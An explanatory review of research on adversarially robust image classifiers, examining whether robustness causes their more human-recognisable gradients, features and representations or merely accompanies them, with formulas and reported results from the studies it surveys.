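# Does robustness make neural network features understandable to people, or only accompany it?

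## What are robust features, and what would make them interpretable?

An adversarially robust machine-learning model keeps giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. A model is interpretable to the extent that people can understand what it has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers pursued robustness mainly for security and reliability, but they unintentionally produced image classifiers that compute much that looks more familiar to people than what ordinary networks compute. Researchers still disagree about whether robustness produces this familiarity or only accompanies it, partly because "robust", "feature" and "interpretable" each have several meanings in the literature.

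### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. According to a caption in the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks*, GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change that no viewer could see.

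To make the change, Goodfellow and colleagues computed how the network's error would change with each pixel value, kept only the sign, and moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that increased the error. A step of that size corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, but the effects of many such steps can add up. If a unit computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs with weights of average size *m*, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the sum by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only ε.

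The perturbation set, written Δ, contains the changes that a model's designers want it to withstand. For images it usually holds every change below a fixed size, where "size" means either the largest change to any one pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the ℓ2 norm). Adversarial training builds this requirement into the training objective. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the network's weights θ solve

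$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here *x* is an input with label *y*, drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and *L* is the loss, a number that is large when the prediction is bad. For each example, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change within Δ can cause in the current network. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses over the data. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and then moves the altered input back into the permitted set. If Δ contains only the zero change, the formula reduces to ordinary training. A standard model is one trained in this ordinary way, and a robust model is one trained to withstand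 changes within some larger Δ.

Robustness is a matter of degree. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, all trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255. On a sample of 1,000 images, these classifiers correctly label 71.0 to 79.7% of the images when unchanged, and 42.2 to 62.3% after a strong automated attack makes changes of that size. Human vision is far more robust, at least to the perturbations that fool networks, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

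### Robust and non-robust features

The vocabulary of robust features comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and let a feature be any function *f* that turns an input into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one. How furry an image looks could be a feature, and so could a faint pattern across thousands of pixels that no one would notice. A feature is useful, to degree ρ > 0, if it agrees with the label on average:

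$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho.$$

It is robustly useful, to degree γ > 0, if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0 is a useful non-robust feature. It helps the classifier on unchanged inputs, but an adversary can change the inputs so that it contributes to wrong predictions.

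*There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the two definitions with an artificial task. One input coordinate equals the label 70% of the time and its opposite 30% of the time, so its average agreement with the label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Many other coordinates are almost pure noise, each with variance 1 and a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount η. For example, with 10,000 of these coordinates and η = 0.03, each alone predicts the label barely better than chance, but their average has the right sign more than 99% of the time, so a standard classifier will use it. If an adversary can move every coordinate by up to 0.06, the strong coordinate's agreement falls to 0.34, so it remains robustly useful (rescaling to unit variance would change these figures a little). Each weak coordinate's agreement falls from 0.03 to −0.03,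 and their average then has the right sign less than 1% of the time. A classifier that must withstand this adversary does best to rely on the strong coordinate and accept 70% accuracy.

Some adversarial examples fall outside these definitions because they exploit quirks of one network's weights rather than any pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, and Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that they could exist.

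The definitions do not mention people either. Whether a feature is robust depends only on the data, the label and Δ. Yet Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". That "thus" needs a separate argument, because a feature could in principle stay predictive under every change in Δ and still mean nothing to anybody. The researchers tested the division into robust and non-robust features by training classifiers on data sets that favoured one kind or the other. The results are evidence about whether both kinds exist, but only indirect evidence about whether people can understand them.

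### Five things called interpretability

Most early claims about robust models concern recognisable gradients. The input gradient is the direction in input space that changes a model's output fastest, and for an image classifier it can be displayed as a picture. Researchers call gradients perceptually aligned when the picture looks to people like meaningful parts of the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) distinguish three things the term has covered, namely gradients that highlight relevant parts of an image, gradients that produce a plausible image of a class when followed step by step, and gradients that look sharper after averaging over noisy copies of the input. How a gradient looks also may not reflect how the model behaves. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) reports that Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021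 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy.

Feature visualisation produces a different kind of picture. A researcher picks one coordinate of a network's representation, which is the vector of activations the network computes at some layer, often the last one before the output. Starting from a photograph or random noise, the researcher then changes the image by gradient steps until that coordinate is large. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that with standard networks the result often looks meaningless or barely differs from the starting image. Researchers can get better pictures by adding a preference for natural-looking images. Ilyas and colleagues object that such preferences hide features the model uses, so a more pleasing picture may be less faithful.

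Interpretability can also mean that individual units, or entries in a learned dictionary, each have one nameable meaning. Many neurons fail this test because they respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain the failure by superposition, a network's encoding of more features than it has dimensions. Directions that outnumber the dimensions must overlap. Suppose feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and points along a direction **v**ᵢ of length one, so that the activation vector **h** is the sum of all the *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ. Reading off feature *j* then gives, in the notation of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*,

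$$\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference, the unwanted activation of feature *j* by features whose directions overlap with its own. It stays small when few features are active together, but an adversary can choose an input that activates many of them at once. To recover the separate features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) used a dictionary of 12,288 entries for 768-dimensional activations, with about 32 entries in use for each token (a word or piece of a word).

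Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" to mean any function of the input. Elhage and colleagues later considered this definition but found it too broad. They preferred to reserve the word for properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. A claim about robust features in one sense therefore may not hold in the other.

A more demanding standard for understanding a model requires a person to predict correctly what it will answer on inputs they have not seen it handle, including when it will be wrong. To measure this, researchers have to collect and score people's predictions, which takes more effort than showing them a gradient and asking whether it looks like a dog.

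Small circuits matter to researchers who want to take a network apart. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that reproduces a given behaviour, and its faithfulness measures how completely it does so. Elimadi keeps only *k* connections working normally, feeds all the others activations from a corrupted prompt, and computes

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})},$$

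where *Y* is the model's score on the task. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully corrupted network, and 1 means that it recovers the full behaviour. The fewer connections a given level of faithfulness requires, the less there is to inspect.

A model can improve on one of these five and not on another. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on the same text, one in the standard way and the other against perturbations of its token embeddings. Both remained more than 99% accurate at choosing which of two names correctly completes a sentence. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 of its dictionary entries were active at the relevant words, against 1,612 for the standard copy. But the robust copy did not always have the smaller circuit. At 70% faithfulness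 it needed 1,000 connections and the standard copy 512; at 85% both needed 1,000; at 95% the robust copy needed 2,000 and the standard copy 16,000. Elimadi does not count anything below 85% as a circuit, and at the two levels that meet this threshold the robust copy's circuit is the same size or smaller. For a rougher account of the behaviour, though, the standard copy is simpler. Lower reconstruction error and fewer active entries also do not show whether a person could name what any entry stands for.

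People may also be poor at predicting a robust model's answers, whatever its gradients look like. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images designed to make robust classifiers disagree and asked people to choose between two labels for each. Seventeen other robust classifiers matched an individual participant's choice 67.3% of the time, while participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. Participants weren't asked to predict the models' answers, but if they had expected the models to choose as they did, they would have been wrong on about a third of these deliberately hard trials.

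### Five explanations, and a reversed arrow

Researchers have offered or implied several causal explanations for why robust models look more interpretable.

According to the direct-cause explanation, robust training removes the features that people cannot recognise, which leaves the model with features they can recognise. Tsipras and colleagues took this view when they attributed the interpretability of robust models to "their reliance solely on robust features".

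Real data lie near a low-dimensional surface in input space called the data manifold. According to the manifold explanation, which Srinivas and colleagues develop, robust training makes gradients point along directions in which real data vary, and people recognise the gradients because of this alignment.

According to the superposition explanation, robust training reduces interference between features, which makes each feature easier to interpret. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that without superposition, each neuron can have a single meaning and carry less noise.

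According to the perturbation-choice explanation, robust features are meaningful to people because researchers choose input changes that people ignore, then train the model to ignore them too. Engstrom and colleagues likewise describe the choice of Δ, the set of allowed perturbations, as a way of selecting which features a model may learn.

According to the measurement explanation, robust training raises scores on the usual tests of interpretability but does not improve human understanding. Research on attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, provides a precedent. Srinivas and colleagues note that judging attribution methods by visual quality encouraged striking maps that did not depend on the model's behaviour.

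Some of these accounts fit together. Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarial training causes small artificial networks to drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features in total and therefore less superposition. The first step belongs to the direct-cause explanation and the last to the superposition explanation.

Interpretability could also cause robustness. If recognisable gradients or separate features make a model harder to fool, then training for them directly should make it more robust, even without adversarial examples in the training data. Srinivas and colleagues cite work by Ganz and colleagues in which approximately enforcing perceptual alignment of the gradients increased robustness. Causation could run in both directions, and each direction needs its own intervention to test it.

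## What did researchers see in the first robust image classifiers?

In 2018 Tsipras and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and Restricted ImageNet, for which they grouped ImageNet's animal photographs into broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects. On each dataset they compared a standard network with networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations. They displayed the gradient of each network's loss with respect to every pixel, only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed the outlines and other visible parts of the objects.

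Tsipras and colleagues also followed the gradient much further than an attacker normally would. They had trained one robust Restricted ImageNet network against changes of Euclidean length up to 1. They then searched for the change of length up to 40 that most increased its loss. The altered photographs often looked like members of a different class, whereas the same search on a standard network gave a noisy copy of the original. Blending the original and altered images in varying proportions produced a smooth transition between classes. Until then, such transitions had required generative models such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Tsipras and colleagues conjectured that robust networks share this ability with GANs because adversarial training and GAN training both minimise a quantity that an opponent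 tries to maximise.

The evidence for all of this was example pictures. Nobody scored how recognisable they were, or how often the effect failed to appear.

### Inside the representation

The following year Engstrom and colleagues studied the representation in the layer just before the output. They used ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network design, and trained it on Restricted ImageNet and on the full ImageNet, with ℓ2 perturbations for the robust versions. Their main experiment, representation inversion, takes a source photograph *x*₁ and a target photograph *x*₂ and looks for a change δ to the source that makes its representation *R* match the target's:

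$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\rVert_2 .$$

Researchers altered a source image until its representation in the network nearly matched that of a target image. If the representation captured what people see, the altered image would have to look like the target. With a standard network it often still looked like the source, but with a robust network it came to resemble the target, regardless of the source. The same was true for targets from classes absent from the training data.

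As part of this experiment, Engstrom and colleagues limited how much the source image could change and measured how close its representation could get to the target's. A small change was enough to close the gap for the standard network, but the robust network needed changes much larger than those used in training. So the robust representation resists change even beyond the immediate neighbourhood of each photograph. The measurement can't establish that the necessary changes are meaningful to people, though, because an image's pixels can change a lot without the image coming to look like anything.

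The researchers visualised features without adding any preference for natural-looking images. In the robust network, visualising a coordinate produced the same recognisable pattern whether they started from different photographs or from noise. The same pattern appeared in the test photographs that activated the coordinate most strongly, which is some evidence that the visualisations reflect how the network handles real images. By stopping as soon as the chosen coordinate exceeded all the others, they could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph while keeping its original content. They chose many of the starting images and some of the coordinates at random, but they judged the results by eye.

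### Drawing with a classifier

If a robust classifier's gradients carry the appearance of a class, they should be enough to generate an image of that class. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class, sampled a rough starting image from it, and changed that image by gradient steps to raise the class's score. They used similar procedures to fill in missing regions, turn horses into zebras and convert sketches into realistic-looking animals. They showed randomly selected examples throughout, which partly addresses the worry about hand-picked pictures.

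Santurkar and colleagues also scored their generated images, with mixed results. The Inception Score is high when a separate, standard classifier confidently assigns the images to a wide range of classes. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, the best generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, BigGAN scored higher, 9.2 to 7.5. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On ImageNet it was 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues explain the discrepancy by noting that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer to other networks and produce confident predictions that raise the Inception Score. This is a small example of the concern behind the measurement explanation. In a test of sharpening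 low-resolution photographs, the robust classifier achieved a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53, barely above the 21.30 of ordinary interpolation.

The ImageNet classifier behind these pictures was only 45% accurate, so a network can generate convincing images of a class without being good at recognising it. The method failed with ℓ∞-robust classifiers trained only to tell horses from zebras. Santurkar and colleagues suggest this is because a model may rely on backgrounds rather than the animals when the task is very simple. A background can be a robust feature even though it isn't what people mean by "zebra".

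The gradients have proved useful outside the original group's demonstrations. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step, produces better images when a robust classifier guides it than when a standard one does.

### Two altered training sets

Ilyas and colleagues set out to separate robust from non-robust features in real data, and here the evidence is almost entirely numerical.

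To build a training set with only robust features, they first trained a robust network. For each CIFAR-10 training image *x*, they computed its representation in that network. They then picked another training image at random, changed it by gradient steps until its representation was close to that of *x*, and gave the result the label of *x*. The features that the robust network uses should then have roughly the same values as in *x*. The other features come from the random starting image, so they have no systematic relation to the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network.

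They then trained new classifiers on both sets without an adversary and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 images. The last two columns give accuracy after an attack limited to the stated Euclidean length.

| Training data | Training method | Unchanged images | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
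| Built with robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Built with standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Removing features from the data therefore gave a classifier considerable robustness, though much less than adversarial training did.

The other experiment used deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, changed the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5 so that a standard network predicted the target, and then labelled the image as the target. They chose targets at random in one version and used a fixed rule in the other, which gave every image the label of the next class in the list, so that every cat, for example, was labelled "deer". To a person, nearly every image in either set looks unchanged and mislabelled.

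Classifiers trained on these sets still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, they reached 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule. On Restricted ImageNet they reached 87.9% and 64.4%. The small perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the target class in real photographs.

The fixed-rule version is the stricter test because the visible content of each image consistently points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned from visible cats labelled "deer" would label real cats as deer. On CIFAR-10, the trained classifier's answers matched the shifted labels on only 16.2% of test images and the true labels on 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with a robust network instead, the answers matched the shifted labels on 65.5% and the true labels on 5.8%. For the random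 version, Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Gabriel Goh, who found that the perturbations also move robust features slightly towards the target, enough to account for a small amount of the accuracy.

### The case for the direct-cause explanation

Those who hold the direct-cause explanation argue that ordinary training rewards a network for using whatever predicts the label, including patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or an ear is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Adversarial training penalizes reliance on non-robust features, so the network relies mainly on robust ones. Changing those features is then the most effective way to change its output, so they appear in its gradients.

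On this view, no explanation of a standard network can be both faithful to it and meaningful to people, however good the method.

The first half of the argument has good support, both from the altered training sets and from an experiment in which Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The classifier trained in the standard way gave weight even to background pixels, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold. A third classifier, trained in the standard way on only the strongly correlated pixels, performed about as well as the adversarially trained one.

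The evidence for the second half, that the surviving features are the recognisable ones, is mostly pictures. Ilyas and colleagues measured the accuracy and robustness of the classifiers they trained on the robust set, but not whether those classifiers' gradients had become easier to recognise. That would have been the more direct test, because the classifiers were trained without adversarial examples. They also say that the perturbation set builds in something about human vision, so their explanation does not rely only on the removal of features.

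The wrong-label experiment shows that people overlook the patterns the classifier learned from, but those patterns were deliberately tiny. A person might miss a faint trace of a dog's nose and still recognise the nose at full strength.

### Are fragile features really foreign to people?

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, recognisable patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, and that these parts look meaningless only in isolation. They contrast such features with ones that respond to statistical accidents of a data set, unrelated to anything a person would recognise.

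Their test combines the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained a classifier on wrongly labelled images with random targets, so it should have learned only non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt from a robust network's representation, in which only robust features should predict the label. If the two kinds of feature were independent, the classifier would do no better than chance. It scored 21.4 to 23.4% on CIFAR-10, depending on how robust the rebuilding network was, and 24.3 to 31.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%.

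To guard against the leak that Goh described, they repeated the test with labels assigned by a fixed rule. Any robust features the classifier learns from these labels should push it towards wrong answers and therefore below chance. It still scored 21.8 to 24.4% on ImageNet, but only 11.1 to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. The ImageNet result is decent evidence of entanglement. The CIFAR-10 result is weak, although even a score slightly above chance is some evidence when the control is biased against it.

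Ilyas and colleagues had already answered a related objection, also from Goh, that a feature could count as useful but non-robust merely because it combines a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. They replied that in that case a classifier trained on the wrongly labelled images could not have generalised, because the fragile part would not help predict the target class. This doesn't rule out Springer and colleagues' proposal, because the small patterns they have in mind are themselves predictive.

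If Springer and colleagues are right, the direct-cause explanation needs amending. Robust training would stop a network from responding to faint fragments of recognisable things, rather than remove features that people could never understand. But their experiment compares classifiers' accuracies and doesn't test whether people can recognise the fragments.

### Do the features survive a change of learning objective?

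Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also dispute the division, but on different grounds. They accept that non-robust features look like noise but deny that they are useful in any deep sense. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images so that a classifier associates it with a label. The pattern predicts the label well but carries no information about the object. They argue that a truly useful feature should help a network whatever its learning objective.

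They therefore trained networks on robust and non-robust image sets with three objectives that use no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy they got when the network had learned from the original images, so a ratio of 1 means no accuracy was lost.

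On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored at least 0.791 under every objective, including ordinary supervised learning, while the non-robust set fell as low as 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet, the robust set scored 0.880 under supervised learning and 0.861 under diffusion, while the non-robust set scored 0.645 under supervised learning and 0.141 under diffusion.

Non-robust features are still useful under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, and they also occur outside supervised learning. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a contrastive network, another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy with them, a supervised one 18.7% and a masked-image one 10.1%. Each training objective seems to have its own non-robust features, whereas robust features work for all of them. This somewhat supports the direct-cause explanation, because features that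 describe the object itself should transfer across objectives.

Their other result fits it less well. They used AutoAttack, a demanding combination of automated attacks, to retest classifiers that had been trained in the ordinary way on the robust CIFAR-10 set. Accuracy fell to about 12% when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. It fell further for networks trained under the other objectives, to 0.23% in the worst case. They conclude that the supposedly robust features are not robust, and that vulnerability must come partly from the model and not only from the data.

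That conclusion is too strong for the supervised case. A change of 4/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 0.87, well above the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. At 0.5, Li and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 18.9%, not far below the original 21.85%. Training details also matter, since robust accuracy at that size ranged from 8.2% with no random alterations of the training images to 20.8% with flips, crops and colour changes. The near-total failure under the other objectives is harder to dismiss. It suggests that the rebuilt images still contain fragile patterns or that ordinary training adds new weaknesses. If fragile patterns do survive in such images, they could also explain some of the above-chance accuracy that Springer and colleagues attribute to entanglement.

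## Does the effect appear across training methods, architectures and datasets?

The researchers who first reported recognisable gradients and features all made their networks robust by adversarial training, and much of their ImageNet evidence came from one architecture, ResNet-50. At every step, adversarial training feeds the network images altered along the network's own gradients, so it could shape those gradients in ways that have little to do with robustness. Tsipras and colleagues had also conjectured that the contest between network and adversary gives robust classifiers their GAN-like abilities. If either idea were right, networks made robust by other means should lack recognisable gradients.

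### Robustness without an adversary

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier robust by adding noise to its input. Someone makes many copies of an image, adds independent random noise to each, and runs an ordinary network on all of them. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that wins most often or, in a variant, the class with the highest average score. If *f* is the network and *z* is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the average scores are

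$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[\,f(x+z)\,].$$

A small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the average cannot move far either. This gives a guarantee that adversarial training lacks. Suppose the top class has average score *p*₁ and the runner-up *p*₂. No change to the image can alter the answer if its Euclidean length is below

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

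where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.05, for example, the guaranteed distance is about 0.73. The formula holds for any *f*. But a network that has only ever processed clean images tends to classify noisy ones badly, so researchers usually train it on noisy images first.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, applied this method to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with added noise and no adversary. They chose starting photographs and target classes at random, then changed each photograph by up to 300 gradient steps to raise the target's score, allowing a total Euclidean change of at most 40. On a 224-by-224 colour image, that is about 0.1 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the smoothed network, the photographs came to resemble the target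 class, much as they did with an adversarially trained network, whereas a standard network only made them noisier. The smoothed network could also generate images from a rough random start, although these often lacked overall coherence. One generated solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

The effect therefore does not require adversarial training or minimax optimization. The evidence is again images that the researchers judged by eye, without scores or human participants.

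The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Smoothing changes both the network, which learns from noisy images, and the gradient, which is averaged over noisy copies (20 in most of the experiments), and averaging alone might make a gradient look cleaner. Kaur and colleagues found that images made with a single noisy copy per step looked only somewhat less developed, but each step drew fresh noise, so 300 steps still involved a good deal of averaging. Testing a noise-trained network without smoothing, and a standard network with it, would have helped to separate the two effects.

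With more noise (σ = 1.0), the procedure tended to produce one coherent object, while with less (σ = 0.25) it scattered parts of the object across the picture. More noise also makes a smoothed network more robust and less accurate, so this looks like a dose-response relationship between robustness and recognisability. But a base network adversarially trained for smoothing had much higher certified accuracy (the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer) and produced pictures of about the same quality. Perhaps the scale of the perturbations matters more than how well the network withstands them.

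The choice of objective also affected the pictures. With the same network, raising the average raw score of the target class gave pictures that looked more like the class than minimising the usual classification loss did. Comparing two networks by their pictures therefore requires the same procedure for both, and even then that procedure may suit one network better.

### Limiting sensitivity directly

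Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks by Regularizing their Input Gradients*, had already tried a more direct method. They added a penalty on the size of the input gradient to the training loss:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\rVert_2^2 .$$

A larger λ trains the network more strongly to keep its output stable when the input changes. On small images of digits and letters, networks trained this way resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, and their gradients were easier to interpret as reasons for a prediction. When attacks did fool these networks, people rated the mistakes as more reasonable.

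Penalising large gradients is less independent of adversarial training than it may seem. For a small Euclidean limit ε on the perturbation, the highest loss an adversary can cause is approximately *L* + ε‖∇ₓ*L*‖₂, so adversarial training with small perturbations also penalises large gradients. The two methods differ for larger perturbations, where this linear approximation fails.

Other researchers build the limit into the network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. If every class score has this property and the top class leads the runner-up by *m*, a change to the input shorter than *m*/2 cannot reverse their order, because each score can move by at most the length of that change. Smoothing imposes a similar limit. Kaur and colleagues explain that applying Φ⁻¹ to an averaged score gives a result that can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance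 the input moves.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Explainable Properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, study networks whose output can change by no more than their input does. They report that gradient maps from these networks concentrate on the important parts of an image and agree well with human explanations on ImageNet. They trained the networks with a loss from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and prove that the gradient then points along the route from one class to the other. Their result therefore concerns the limit on output changes combined with this particular loss.

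The limit on sensitivity could hardly be enough by itself. Dividing all of a standard network's scores by a large constant makes them as insensitive as one likes, but the network still gives the same answers, and the gradients of its scores point in the same directions and look just as noisy. A network changes when it has to keep the classes well apart while its sensitivity stays low. Adversarial training and smoothing both impose that demand in some form, which may be why they produce similar pictures. Srinivas and colleagues compared four robust training objectives to investigate the mechanism.

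### Do different architectures arrive at the same features?

If robustness itself favours features that people recognise, the effect should appear across different architectures (arrangements of a network's layers and connections). The largest body of evidence is on a related question, whether robust networks with different architectures resemble each other.

To compare two networks, researchers usually run both on the same *N* images and collect their activations in two matrices, **R** and **R**′, with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, they compute linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

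$$\mathrm{CKA}(\mathbf{R},\mathbf{R}')=\frac{\lVert \mathbf{R}'^{\top}\mathbf{R}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{R}\rVert_F\,\lVert \mathbf{R}'^{\top}\mathbf{R}'\rVert_F},$$

where the subscript *F* means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the neurons of one network vary together with those of the other.

Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, argue that centered kernel alignment (CKA) overestimates similarity, because different features raise the score if they occur together in photographs. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (2022), Jones gives the example of one network that detects cats' ears and another that detects cats' tails. Their CKA is high because both respond to most photographs of cats.

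Jones and colleagues address this problem with the representation inversion that Engstrom and colleagues used. In their example, they change a photograph of a toucan until its representation matches that of a cat in a network that recognizes cats by their tails. This gives the toucan a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. A network that recognizes cats by their ears does not respond to the changed image, so the similarity score between the two networks falls. Across nine ImageNet architectures, Jones reports an average similarity of 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower values on inverted ones.

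On this stricter measure, Jones and colleagues found that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. They proposed that robust training leaves so few workable solutions that different architectures converge on much the same representation. If that is correct, studying one robust network would teach us about all the others. They also found that robust and standard networks overlap asymmetrically, and concluded that their representations are heavily entangled. This fits Springer and colleagues' earlier evidence that non-robust features are related to robust ones.

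In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same measure. Starting from random pixels, they search for an image that a reference network represents almost exactly as it represents a given photograph. They then test whether a second network also represents the two alike, and score this over many photographs with CKA. The networks in each pair they tested were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initial weights. Each pair gets two scores because either network can serve as the reference.

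| Pair of ResNet-18 networks | Ordinary CKA | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |

The standard pair is slightly more similar than the robust pair under ordinary CKA, but the robust pair is much more similar under the new measure. To test the worst case, Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the reference network represented the same way as the original but that the other network represented as differently as possible. They succeeded about equally well with both pairs. So robust networks agree on typical images, but a determined search can still find images that two of them represent differently.

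### A retest with more datasets

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet, ImageNet100 (a 100-class subset of ImageNet) and CIFAR-10. They used up to seven convolutional networks per dataset and four similarity measures, including CKA. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. On ordinary images, it rose clearly on ImageNet, but on the other two datasets the only measure that rose significantly was the one that compares which other images lie nearest to a given image in each representation.

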